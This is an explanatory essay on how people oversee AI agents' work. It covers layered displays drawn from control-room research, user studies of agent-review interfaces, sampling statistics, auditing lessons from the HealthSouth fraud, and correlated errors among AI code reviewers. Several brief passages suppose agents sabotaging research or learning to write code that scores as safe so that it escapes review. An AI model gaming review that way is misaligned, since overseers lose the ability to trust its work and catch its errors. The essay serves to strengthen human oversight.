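A clickable count of over-refunded orders is a small layered view. When it goes from 0 to 1, the owner can open the order, then the refund, then the calculation behind it, and then the code. Unlike a summary, this view loses nothing, because the full record is a few clicks away. But she opens the order only because the count changed. While the count is 0, she can still reach the code but has no reason to look at it.

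### From a plant's purpose to its nuts and bolts

Layered views come largely from research on power stations. Control rooms used to have a separate indicator for every sensor, which could mean thousands of indicators. Rasmussen and Lind argued in *Coping with complexity* (1981) that such a panel offers only one level of detail, which has to be the finest that operators will ever need. They thought a plant's complexity depended on how closely people looked at it, just as even a simple object looks complicated under a microscope. They therefore wanted computers to let operators choose the level of detail.

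An operator can view a plant in less detail by grouping parts into larger units, from nuts and bolts to pumps to the whole plant. She can also change the kind of description, from what the equipment is made of to what it is for. Rasmussen divided these descriptions into five levels, known as the **abstraction hierarchy**. The last column of this table applies them to the refund system.

| Level | In a power plant | In the shop |
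|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Producing electricity safely | Returning what customers paid for the goods they send back |
| Abstract function | Flows and balances of mass and energy | Money received, refunded and kept for each order |
| General function | Heat transfer, control loops | Deciding who qualifies, working out the amount, paying it |
| Physical function | What particular pumps and valves do | What particular programs and the payment provider do |
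| Physical form | The shape, material and location of parts | The files and lines of code |

A higher level leaves out detail, but Rasmussen and Lind stressed that it also adds information. A complete list of pipes and pumps doesn't include the principle that energy entering the plant must leave it or build up inside. Likewise, the owner could read every line of her refund code without finding the rule that refunds on an order mustn't exceed the payment. An operator finds a fault by comparing what the higher levels require with what happens at the lower levels, where the fault's cause lies. In the shop, for example, the purpose requires a refund of £48, but the code produces £60.

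Rasmussen and Lind recommended working from the top down when something goes wrong. The operator first judges the consequences for safety and production and decides whether to shut the plant down. Then she looks for other equipment that could do the job, and finally for the broken part. The owner could similarly pause refunds, go back to the old system, and then pay a programmer to find the faulty line.

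They also noticed that skilled operators have firm expectations about the plant and check an instrument only when they have doubts. These operators also learn to rely on one or two convenient signs of what is happening inside. This is efficient until a fault changes how the plant behaves and the usual signs mislead them, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island.

### Experiments on diagnosing faults

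In 1992 Kim Vicente and Rasmussen turned the hierarchy into a method for designing screens, called **ecological interface design**. The screen shows the higher levels as well as the state of each component, and draws the relations between them as shapes people can read at a glance. For example, a drawing of the water entering and leaving a tank can show whether the level should be rising.

Vicente tested the idea on DURESS, a simulated plant with two reservoirs of heated water. The abstract of *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* describes an experiment in which people watched the plant behave normally, develop a fault or change at random, then had to diagnose the event and recall the plant's state. Some saw only the physical components, while others saw the functions too. According to Ham and Yoon's *Design of Information Content and Layout for Process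 Control*, the results that Vicente and his colleagues published in 1995 showed that the ecological display was better for diagnosis, but that people needed theoretical expertise to get the most from it.

Later experiments on DURESS gave similar results. In 1996 Pawlak and Vicente found that people using an ecological display detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately. Two years later Janzen and Vicente found that people who often looked at the higher levels did better than those who relied mainly on physical readings. The higher levels may have helped them, or the people who understood the plant best may have been more likely to use those levels.

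Of the 12 earlier studies that Ham and Yoon list, nine tested only students. Eleven combined the extra information with new graphics, so it is hard to tell which helped. Ham and Yoon therefore kept special graphics to a minimum in their own experiments, in which students diagnosed faults in a simulated cooling system of a nuclear plant. Adding a higher level of information improved performance. It helped more when the layout showed which function each component served, even though the information was otherwise the same. But in an earlier study by Yoon and Hammer, the extra information made diagnosis worse.

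These results suggest that layers work best when a reviewer can see how each one depends on the next. Non-experts may benefit less because they may lack the theory that links the levels. In organisations, different people often handle different levels. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2006), in *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams*, found that managers worked mostly with purposes and abstract functions, and operators with physical functions and parts. The shop owner, like a manager with no operators, can judge the top two rows of the table but needs help with the bottom two.

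The higher levels of an ecological display for a power plant come from measurements and the laws of physics. If the display shows more water entering a tank than leaving it and the tank isn't filling, there is a leak or a faulty sensor. The top layer of a view of AI work, however, is usually text written by the agent or another model, so a mistake in the code may not show up in it.

### What makes a reviewer open a layer

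The earlier proof about identical views also applies to the top layer. If good and bad work look the same there, and the reviewer has nothing else to go on, she opens the same boxes in both cases and finds the error only if it is in one of them. If she stops at the top layer, she can't tell the good work from the bad.

Suppose the work has three levels with ten boxes to choose from at each, which makes 1,000 pieces of code at the bottom. One piece contains an error. If the labels are uninformative and the reviewer follows a single path down, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it. If the labels lead her to the right box 80% of the time at every level, her chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. But if the labels at one level are uninformative, her chance drops to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 6%.

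The owner's view of the refund system has only three boxes at the top, so she can open them all. Whether she notices the error in the code depends on the worked example in the box for the amount. If the example uses a full-price order, she sees a correct refund and has no reason to go further. If the example runs the same code on a discounted order, she sees £60 where she expected £48.

### Three studies of people checking a web agent

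The most detailed evidence on this problem comes from a Microsoft Research paper, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a system that lets an agent use a web browser and run code while a person watches or takes over. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with AI agents.

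In the first study, people used the standard display, which lists the agent's planned steps and, under each step, the individual actions with screenshots. A person can collapse a step to see only its summary. One task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The participants and agents did better on the other two tasks. Five of the ten attempts at collecting recipes ended with a wrong result, as did one of the nine attempts at ordering a pizza.

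The most common problem in the aquarium task, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

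The person and the agent produced these failures together, so they don't measure how often people miss errors in finished work. One participant described using the layers by starting from the summary and clicking on a part of it "if I see signs of inaccuracy". An estimated price looks much like a real one, so it gives no such sign.

#### Three ways to summarise a run

The second study compared three shorter views of finished runs:

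- **Flowchart.** A diagram showed the agent's main steps in order.
- **Citation.** A short text justified the answer, with links from its claims to screenshots.
- **Specification.** A checklist showed what had to be true of a correct answer and whether the agent had met each requirement. Below it was a list of assumptions, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests.

Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also open the full list of actions at any time.

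| View | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart was the worst at revealing errors. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can get a wrong result by carrying out a sensible step badly, and a diagram of the steps doesn't show that. The specification drew people's attention to the result and also showed what the agent had failed to find.

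The percentages for wrong answers correspond to catching 9, 12 and 15 out of 23, so the best and worst views differ by only six judgements. People also used each view on different tasks, and those for the specification may have been easier. The specification took the longest, partly because people felt cut off from what the agent had done. They went back to the full list of actions eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations.

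#### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the team combined the best parts of these designs. The new interface showed requirements and assumptions, and clicking on one took the reader to the matching action and screenshot. A requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

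Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as **effect sizes**, which express the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. People who caught an error took an average of 271 seconds with the standard display and 230 with the new one, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds in each group. Dividing the 41-second difference by 62 gives about 0.66. After a correction for small samples, the measure is called Hedges' g, and its value here is 0.65. The published figure is −0.65 because people were faster with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

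| What they measured | Standard | New | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time over all tasks | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence intervals, which give the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, are very wide because the study had so few people. The 41-second saving could reflect anything from a large improvement to a slight slowdown. The accuracy result fits anything from a moderate decline to a large gain.

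The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the standard display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole improvement came from people no longer rejecting right answers.

When people missed an error with the new interface, though, they were more confident that the answer was right. This is the only result in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does. The team calculated nine intervals in all. If none of the effects were real and the nine were independent, at least one interval would still exclude zero about 37% of the time. The result alone is therefore weak evidence that better layers make people overconfident.

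This may be because the researchers, who prepared the check marks by hand, based them on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reader saw a green check mark. One participant said the check mark made the system seem "100% confident". People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

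The study may underrate the interface because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves, which would reduce any difference between the displays. At home, people would probably put in less effort. It is unclear whether that would make the better interface more useful or the green check marks more dangerous.

### Showing only the evidence

Another approach is to remove everything the reviewer doesn't need. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) marked the steps needed to check the final answer in each of 96 web agent runs. Only 297 of the 1,177 steps (25%) were needed. Most of the others were dead ends, failed clicks, or scrolling and loading pages.

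The HANSEL tool uses an AI model to pick out the web pages that matter. It then opens live copies of them in the state the agent saw, with the same search terms and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. In one run, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched in Highland Park, a different city. With HANSEL, a reviewer sees the highlighted location and can correct it there without restarting the search.

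The tool found 182 of the 211 pages that mattered (86.3%) and selected 45 that didn't. The 29 it missed are more worrying, because a reviewer who sees a tidy set of evidence has no obvious reason to suspect that a page is missing. An empty set is informative, though. When an agent answered a question about bars in Philadelphia from memory, the tool had no pages to show, so a reviewer could see at once that the agent hadn't looked anything up.

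Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary chat display that linked to the agent's sources. If the agent's answer was wrong, they had to submit the right one. On the tasks they got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. The saving was nearly the same over all 112 trials, which matters because counting only correct answers could mislead if people using HANSEL also made more quick mistakes.

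The effect on accuracy was much less clear. People submitted a correct answer 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, they got the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without. Their average confidence showed a statistically significant rise, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Higher confidence is reasonable if people have good evidence, but Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had carried them out correctly.

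HANSEL and the Microsoft interface therefore seem to save time more reliably than they help people catch errors. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain in accuracy, but on an easier task. Its interface shows an agent's run at several levels of detail, from a timeline to the raw messages. Eight people answered questions such as how an agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. With the interface, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%.

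In the AgentGUI study, every question told people what to look for, and the researchers also gave guidance on where to find it. The study therefore didn't test whether people would think of the questions themselves. Good layers clearly help someone who already has a question. For example, the owner could find the discount rule in a minute if somebody asked her how the system treats discounts.

### Research with many branches

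The tasks so far had answers that a reviewer could check against the truth. Open-ended research is harder to review because the agent also chooses which questions to pursue. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda, calls this "direction-focused" work. There may be no fixed goal to judge the agent's progress against, so the reviewer has to judge its choices along the way. She needs to know which paths the agent tried, abandoned, or never explored. It might have skipped a path for a good reason, for lack of time, through incompetence, or to sabotage the work.

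Errors also spread in such work. Suppose an agent starts with three lines of research and each line leads to three more, for a total of four levels and 120 pieces of work. A mistake in one of the first three can invalidate 40 pieces, but a mistake at the last level affects only one. A reviewer who reads the newest findings first may be checking careful work that depends on an early mistake.

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents for this kind of work. All of them had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another caught a single incorrect condition in the code that invalidated a whole experiment, but only because an expert could tell that the result looked suspicious.

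Their system, Atlas, organises a run in three layers similar to Rasmussen's: the goal, the decisions, and what the agent produced. The research goal is the root of a tree, and the branches are the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. Opening a branch shows what the agent did, why, and which papers, experiments or findings resulted. The user can also arrange those results in six ways, including a timeline, a table, and a graph that links each finding to the experiment behind it.

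Suh and colleagues describe how an imaginary researcher, Paul, might use it. He groups the papers by topic and notices that one topic has very few. He sees in the tree that the agent ruled out this line of research because it considered the question underspecified, and he marks it as worth another look. Later he opens the experiment behind a confidently stated finding and sees that the agent counted an answer as correct only if the wording matched exactly, which he thinks is too strict. The small number of papers gave him a reason to look into the first problem, but he opened the experiment out of curiosity about a striking result and might not have done so for a dull one.

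Fourteen researchers tested Atlas on runs about their own research questions. On average, a run lasted 84 minutes and produced about 170 items, and the agent put off 22 options and ruled out six. Each person reviewed one run with Atlas and another with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. Their median rating for how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Their reported workload on a 20-point scale was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it.

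The ordinary display also contained the options the agent had rejected, but they were scattered through a long text and participants often didn't find them. With the tree, eight of the 14 participants treated the rejected options as a list of things they might try next.

All these results are people's own ratings. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors. In the Microsoft and HANSEL studies, people became more confident without a clear gain in accuracy, so reviewers' feeling that they understand the run better is weak evidence that they would find a mistake in it.

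A trial with six of the participants, lasting about a week, produced a more concrete success. One of them had gathered from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run properly, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Most of the six, however, stayed in the chat, where they would not have seen this correction, and didn't discover the other ways of arranging the results on their own. One participant also distrusted the grouping by topic because it wasn't clear how Atlas had formed the groups. Rasmussen and Lind had warned in 1981 that if a computer's overview doesn't match how people think about the system, they have to evaluate the computer's processing as well as the plant.

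Another limit is that a tree of decisions can show a path the agent considered and rejected, but not one that never occurred to the agent. Better design can't fully remove this limit. An agent that overlooks the best explanation for a result will produce the same tree as an agent working on a problem where no such explanation exists.

To find a missing path, the reviewer needs a list that doesn't come from the agent. She could write down the approaches she expects before opening the tree, or ask a colleague to do so. A second AI model could help too, though it may overlook the same things. One neuroscientist in the Atlas interviews had built something similar by hand, a table with brain areas as rows, phases of the task as columns, and the verdict on each hypothesis in the cells. An untested combination appears there as an empty cell, which gives the reviewer a reason to ask about it even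 if neither she nor the agent had thought of it. The table can't reveal a brain area that nobody included as a row.

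## Spot checks and choosing what to read

A reviewer who opens only the items that look odd will never read the work that looks fine. A spot check avoids this because she reads part of the work in full, whether or not she suspects a problem. How much she learns depends on how many items she reads, how she picks them, and whether she would recognise an error.

### What a clean sample is worth

Suppose one return in ten at the shop involves a discount code. The owner picks 30 of last month's refunds at random and compares each with what the customer paid. Each refund has a 90% chance of being correct, so the chance that all 30 are correct is 0.9³⁰, about 4%. She has about a 96% chance of finding the mistake, without reading any code or thinking of discounts beforehand.

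In general, if a share p of the items contain an error, a random pick misses the errors with probability 1 − p, and n picks all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. If one item in 1,000 is bad, reading 100 items finds a bad one only 9.5% of the time. For a 95% chance, the reader needs 0.999ⁿ to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3,000 items.

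She also has to recognise the error. If she recognises 40% of the errors she sees, p becomes 0.4p in the formula, and she needs about 7,500 items. This figure assumes that she has an independent 40% chance of recognising each error. If she instead always recognises two kinds of error in five and never the other three, and the work contains only one kind, reading more cannot raise her chance of finding an error above 40%.

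The same formula applies when a reviewer finds no errors in a sample. If 3% of items were bad, 100 random items would all be good about 5% of the time. A clean sample of 100 therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 3%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of items gives a good approximation of this limit. If the reviewer recognizes only 40% of bad items, the limit for 100 items rises to about 7%.

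An error rate of 3% may be fine for small mistakes. If each one costs the shop £12, the average cost is at most 36p per refund. But if each error deletes the customer database, even one in 1,000 is far too many, and a clean sample of 100 can't rule out that rate.

Sampling helps even less when a single action does the damage. If one of the agent's 900 logged actions deleted something important, a reviewer's chance of reading that action equals the share of the log she reads. She must read 855 of the 900 actions to have a 95% chance.

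### How auditors use samples

Financial auditors give an opinion on a company's accounts without checking every transaction. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies, and its standard *AS 2315* covers sampling.

Auditors look for **material** errors, those large enough to matter to someone relying on the financial statements. Before sampling, the auditor sets a "tolerable misstatement", the largest error an account could contain without making the statements materially wrong. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor checks 50 of an account's 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatement. The sample is a twentieth of the items, so the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole account. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, the auditor would need to do more work on the account.

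If an error in a single item could exceed the tolerable amount, auditors normally examine that item individually and sample only from the rest. This deals with many rare, severe errors, because a transaction's size is visible in advance. Lines of code have no comparable figure to show how much harm an error could do, and a line that deletes a database can be as short as one that changes a colour.

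The standard also warns that an auditor can check every item and still miss a material error, by using the wrong procedure or failing to recognise what a document shows. For example, checking recorded sales can't reveal sales that nobody recorded, so the auditor has to start from other records, such as shipping documents. Likewise, to find refunds that the system failed to pay, the shop owner should start from the returned parcels, not the list of refunds.

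As further safeguards, auditors must be independent of the company, and investors can sue them for doing the job badly. Executives who falsify accounts risk prison. An AI agent can't be sued or imprisoned, so any legal pressure has to fall on the people who build it, deploy it or approve its work.

### The entries that HealthSouth's auditors didn't question

These safeguards failed at HealthSouth, a US chain of rehabilitation hospitals and clinics. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company, alleging that it had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* describes how accounting staff balanced the false earnings with false assets spread over the company's many facilities.

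The staff knew that the auditors questioned additions to a facility's assets only above a certain amount, so they kept the false additions below it. They also varied the amounts, because identical entries would have looked suspicious. According to a second SEC complaint, against five employees, the false entries in one employee's accounts sometimes totaled nearly $80 million a quarter, split among many accounts.

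Even if the auditors had examined every addition above their threshold, they would have missed the false ones below it. A random sample of all the entries might have included some, but the auditors would still have had to recognise them as false. When they did question a false entry at one facility, staff altered an invoice for a real purchase at another facility and gave it to them. A larger sample wouldn't have solved this problem, because the evidence came from the company being audited. Asking the supplier for its own copy of the invoice, or looking for the equipment, might have exposed the fraud.

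The threat of punishment didn't prevent it either. A court sentenced a former HealthSouth finance chief to five years in prison, according to *Former HealthSouth CFO Settles with SEC* (2006). Prosecutors put the overstatement at $2.7 billion, but a jury acquitted the founder, Richard Scrushy, of all criminal charges, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Poised to File Civil Charges Against Scrushy*.

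### When many outputs share one mistake

Random sampling works even when errors cluster, as long as the reader samples from all the reports. In practice, people often read whatever is at hand. Suppose a reviewer reads 20 reports from each of five agent runs, and an agent that starts from a false assumption gets all 20 of its reports wrong. She has then made only five independent checks, one per run. If all 100 reports are fine, she can conclude only that fewer than about 45% of such runs are faulty.

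Adding reviewers has the same limit. Suppose ten AI reviewers check the refund system, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking the discount mistake. If their errors are independent, all ten overlook it about once in ten million times. But if half of that 20% comes from an assumption they all share, such as that "price" means list price, all ten overlook it about 10% of the time, so the nine extra reviewers only halve the risk.

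Statisticians express this as an effective number of reviewers. If k reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand reviewers are worth about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) calculates.

For AI models the correlation can be much higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.79. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some of the models' "errors" may be defensible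 readings, since the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagree.

The pattern also appears on questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Better models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

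A person who shares the mistaken assumption also has no chance of recognising the error, so the formula gives her a zero chance of finding it however many items she reads. She needs a different source of information, such as the customer's bank statement, more than another item or another reader.

In one case from 2026, more context helped an automated reviewer find a bug. The bug made Claude Code discard its record of its own reasoning on every turn, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic reports that the change that introduced it had passed tests and multiple human and automated reviews. According to InfoQ (2026), when the company later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty changes, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug if it had enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 missed it.

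### Reading what looks risky

When reviewers choose work at random, most of what they read is harmless. They can instead read what could do the most damage, such as code that is hard to undo, code that protects against attackers, or code that another model has flagged. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, suggests asking what happens if a change breaks, how long the code will live, and how many people need to understand it.

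Without such a rule, people tend to read only what their deadlines allow. Osmani cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, showing that the number of changes merged without review rose 31.3% as teams adopted AI. He points out that this happened without anyone deciding to stop reviewing changes.

#### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI uses a model to review every code change in its internal repositories. The company's paper *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* reports that more than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, and that 52.7% of its comments led the author to change the code. These figures are good signs that the comments are useful, but they don't measure what the reviewer misses, because they cover only the comments it made.

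Suppose a set of changes contains 100 errors. One reviewer comments on 30 of them and gets 25 positive reactions. Another comments on 90 and gets 75. Both have a positive rate of 83%, but the first missed 70 errors and the second missed 10.

OpenAI chose to miss some errors. Its engineers wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

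For example, suppose a suspicion has a 20% chance of being right and would save four hours if it were. If checking it takes half an hour and the trust lost through a false alarm counts as another half-hour, the expected value of reporting it is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.4, or −0.1 hours, so the reviewer should say nothing. This is sensible, since developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. But about two of every ten such suspicions the reviewer withholds are real errors.

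OpenAI tested how many errors the reviewer finds, using problems people had already identified. This test can't count errors that both the reviewer and people missed. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, which is better evidence about missed errors, but OpenAI gives no figure.

Maja Trębacz, who worked on the reviewer, described two further problems in her talk. People had begun to rely on a clean review as proof that code was safe. The same model also wrote and reviewed the code, so it might come to write code that avoided the reviewer's objections by default. Trębacz once dismissed a comment on her own code and took an hour to discover that the reviewer was right, so people's reactions to the comments can also be mistaken.

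#### What risk-based selection misses

Meta gives every code change a risk score. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause production incidents, whereas reading a random 10% would catch about 10% of them. The remaining 40% of the harmful changes go unflagged.

Meta uses the score, together with fixed rules and an AI reviewer, to let low-risk changes through without waiting for a person. By the time of the paper, the system had landed 331,720 changes. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them at one-third of the rate. These rates suggest that the selection is much better at avoiding serious failures than ordinary ones. They don't prove that skipping human review was harmless, because Meta had selected these changes for looking safe. Some errors may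 appear in neither figure, because developers can fix a fault without reversing the change or declaring an incident.

Choosing places to read within a change is harder. Another Meta system is designed to pick out the parts of a change that most need a person's attention. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. The system flagged 58% of them as needing a comment, but its top five picks included the location of a known defect in only about 10%. It used Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, and may have found other problems that the human reviewers missed.

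Meta let some authors review their own changes with this system's help and attributed no defects to those changes. Developers still reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Authors chose whether to take part, so the system may not have caused the difference, but the lack of attributed defects doesn't show that the changes had none.

Newer models still miss many errors. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 55 faulty patches that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests but failed a stricter test. Opus 5.5 accepted 25 at its highest setting in the study, and every other combination of model and setting accepted more. Some of these acceptances may have been right, because for 32 of the 55 patches the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked. Asking Opus to repeat 20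 reviews didn't help, as it changed none of its verdicts.

Models also tend to miss particular kinds of problem. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. The AI reviewers commented more on formatting than people did, and less on what was missing. Under a strict definition of a match, three AI reviewers together raised only 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. A person who reads only what a model flags will therefore see few of the omissions.

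Real incidents are a better test of automated review than other reviewers' comments. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. That is a substantial gain, since these bugs had all reached users, but automated review would still have missed the rest.

### Why a reviewer needs both

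Suppose a team has 10,000 changes, of which 50 would cause an incident, and a risk score as good as the one in Meta's example. If people read the riskiest 1,000, they see 30 of the 50. If they read 1,000 at random, they see about five. A team that wants to prevent the most harm this month should start with the riskiest changes.

But the team doesn't know about the 20 harmful changes among the other 9,000. It will learn of any that cause incidents, but some errors, like the shop's overpaid refunds, never do. Suppose people also read 300 of the 9,000 at random and find one harmful change. Each change they read stands for 30, so the best estimate is that about 30 of the 9,000 are harmful, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about 165.

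Reading changes at random is much better than reading only high-scoring ones for detecting when the risk score has stopped working. If a new coding agent puts the same mistake into 5% of the changes that score as safe, someone who reads 100 of those changes at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one example, provided they recognise it. A team that reads only high-scoring changes will see none of these examples.

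A random sample is also harder to evade. HealthSouth's staff could hide their entries because they knew which ones the auditors would question. An agent rewarded for getting its changes approved could learn to write changes that score as safe. It can't avoid a random sample this way if someone else draws the sample after the work is finished.

Auditors combine the two methods by examining every large item and sampling the rest. Anthropic's staff similarly read both the interactions cited in a usage report and a random selection of others. Reviewers need to tally the two sets separately, because errors are more common among risky items and combining the results would make the work as a whole look worse than it is.

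The shop owner's programmer has time to read three of the fourteen files. The programmer could read the file that calculates refunds, the file that sends the money, and one of the other twelve chosen at random. The discount mistake is in the file that calculates refunds, and the programmer should catch it if the owner has explained that customers get back what they paid. The randomly chosen file will probably be fine, but if the owner has one checked in every rewrite, she will gradually learn whether the files nobody worries about can be trusted.

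## What non-expert reviewers catch and miss

The programmer who opens the refund file could still miss the mistake in it. Any review in which a person decides has this weakness. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people notice unflagged errors in an AI agent's work.

Researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read, edit or run it, or question the agent, before handing it over. The code had to pass automatic checks before it could be handed over, but the researchers said these covered only basic functions. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it contained an error that the checks didn't detect.

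The shop owner would have cared about one of these silent errors. The program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's charges to get the balance, but it ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome, or 39%.

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent errors fixed |
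|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The beginners' figure is about two errors out of twelve, so it could easily have come out differently. Still, the trend with skill was statistically significant. However, people who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed an error. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the extra time probably went into the repair.

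### Where the checking broke down

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested a particular risk, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the error. Participants didn't understand the evidence in five of those cases. They recognised the error in the other 30 and fixed it in 26 of them. They fixed two more errors without a targeted test.

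Only nine of the 43 misses happened after the participant had obtained evidence of the error. In the other 34, the participant never tried the case that would have exposed it. This is mildly encouraging for the shop owner, because choosing such a case often depends more on knowing the business than on knowing Python, and she knows what a balance should be after a full refund. But the study didn't test people on their own businesses, and she might overlook discounts just as participants overlooked refunds.

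Feedback seemed to help people choose better tests. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent errors, up from 10 of 36. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose relevant ones more often and interpreted the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The overall rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the errors in the billing task and 8% in another. The tasks were short, and everyone could read at least simple code. Results would probably be worse with larger programs and with reviewers who can't read code. A third of the tasks contained a silent error, which is far more than a good agent should produce, and people are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

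### Why attention fades after success

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask the person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even a motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if the machine makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell when a decision is wrong.

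When a system keeps working, people check it less, which psychologists call **complacency**. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several flight-simulation tasks at once, one of them automated. People missed far more of the automation's failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied. The effect disappeared when watching the automation was their only task, but someone who reviews AI work while running a shop has other tasks too.

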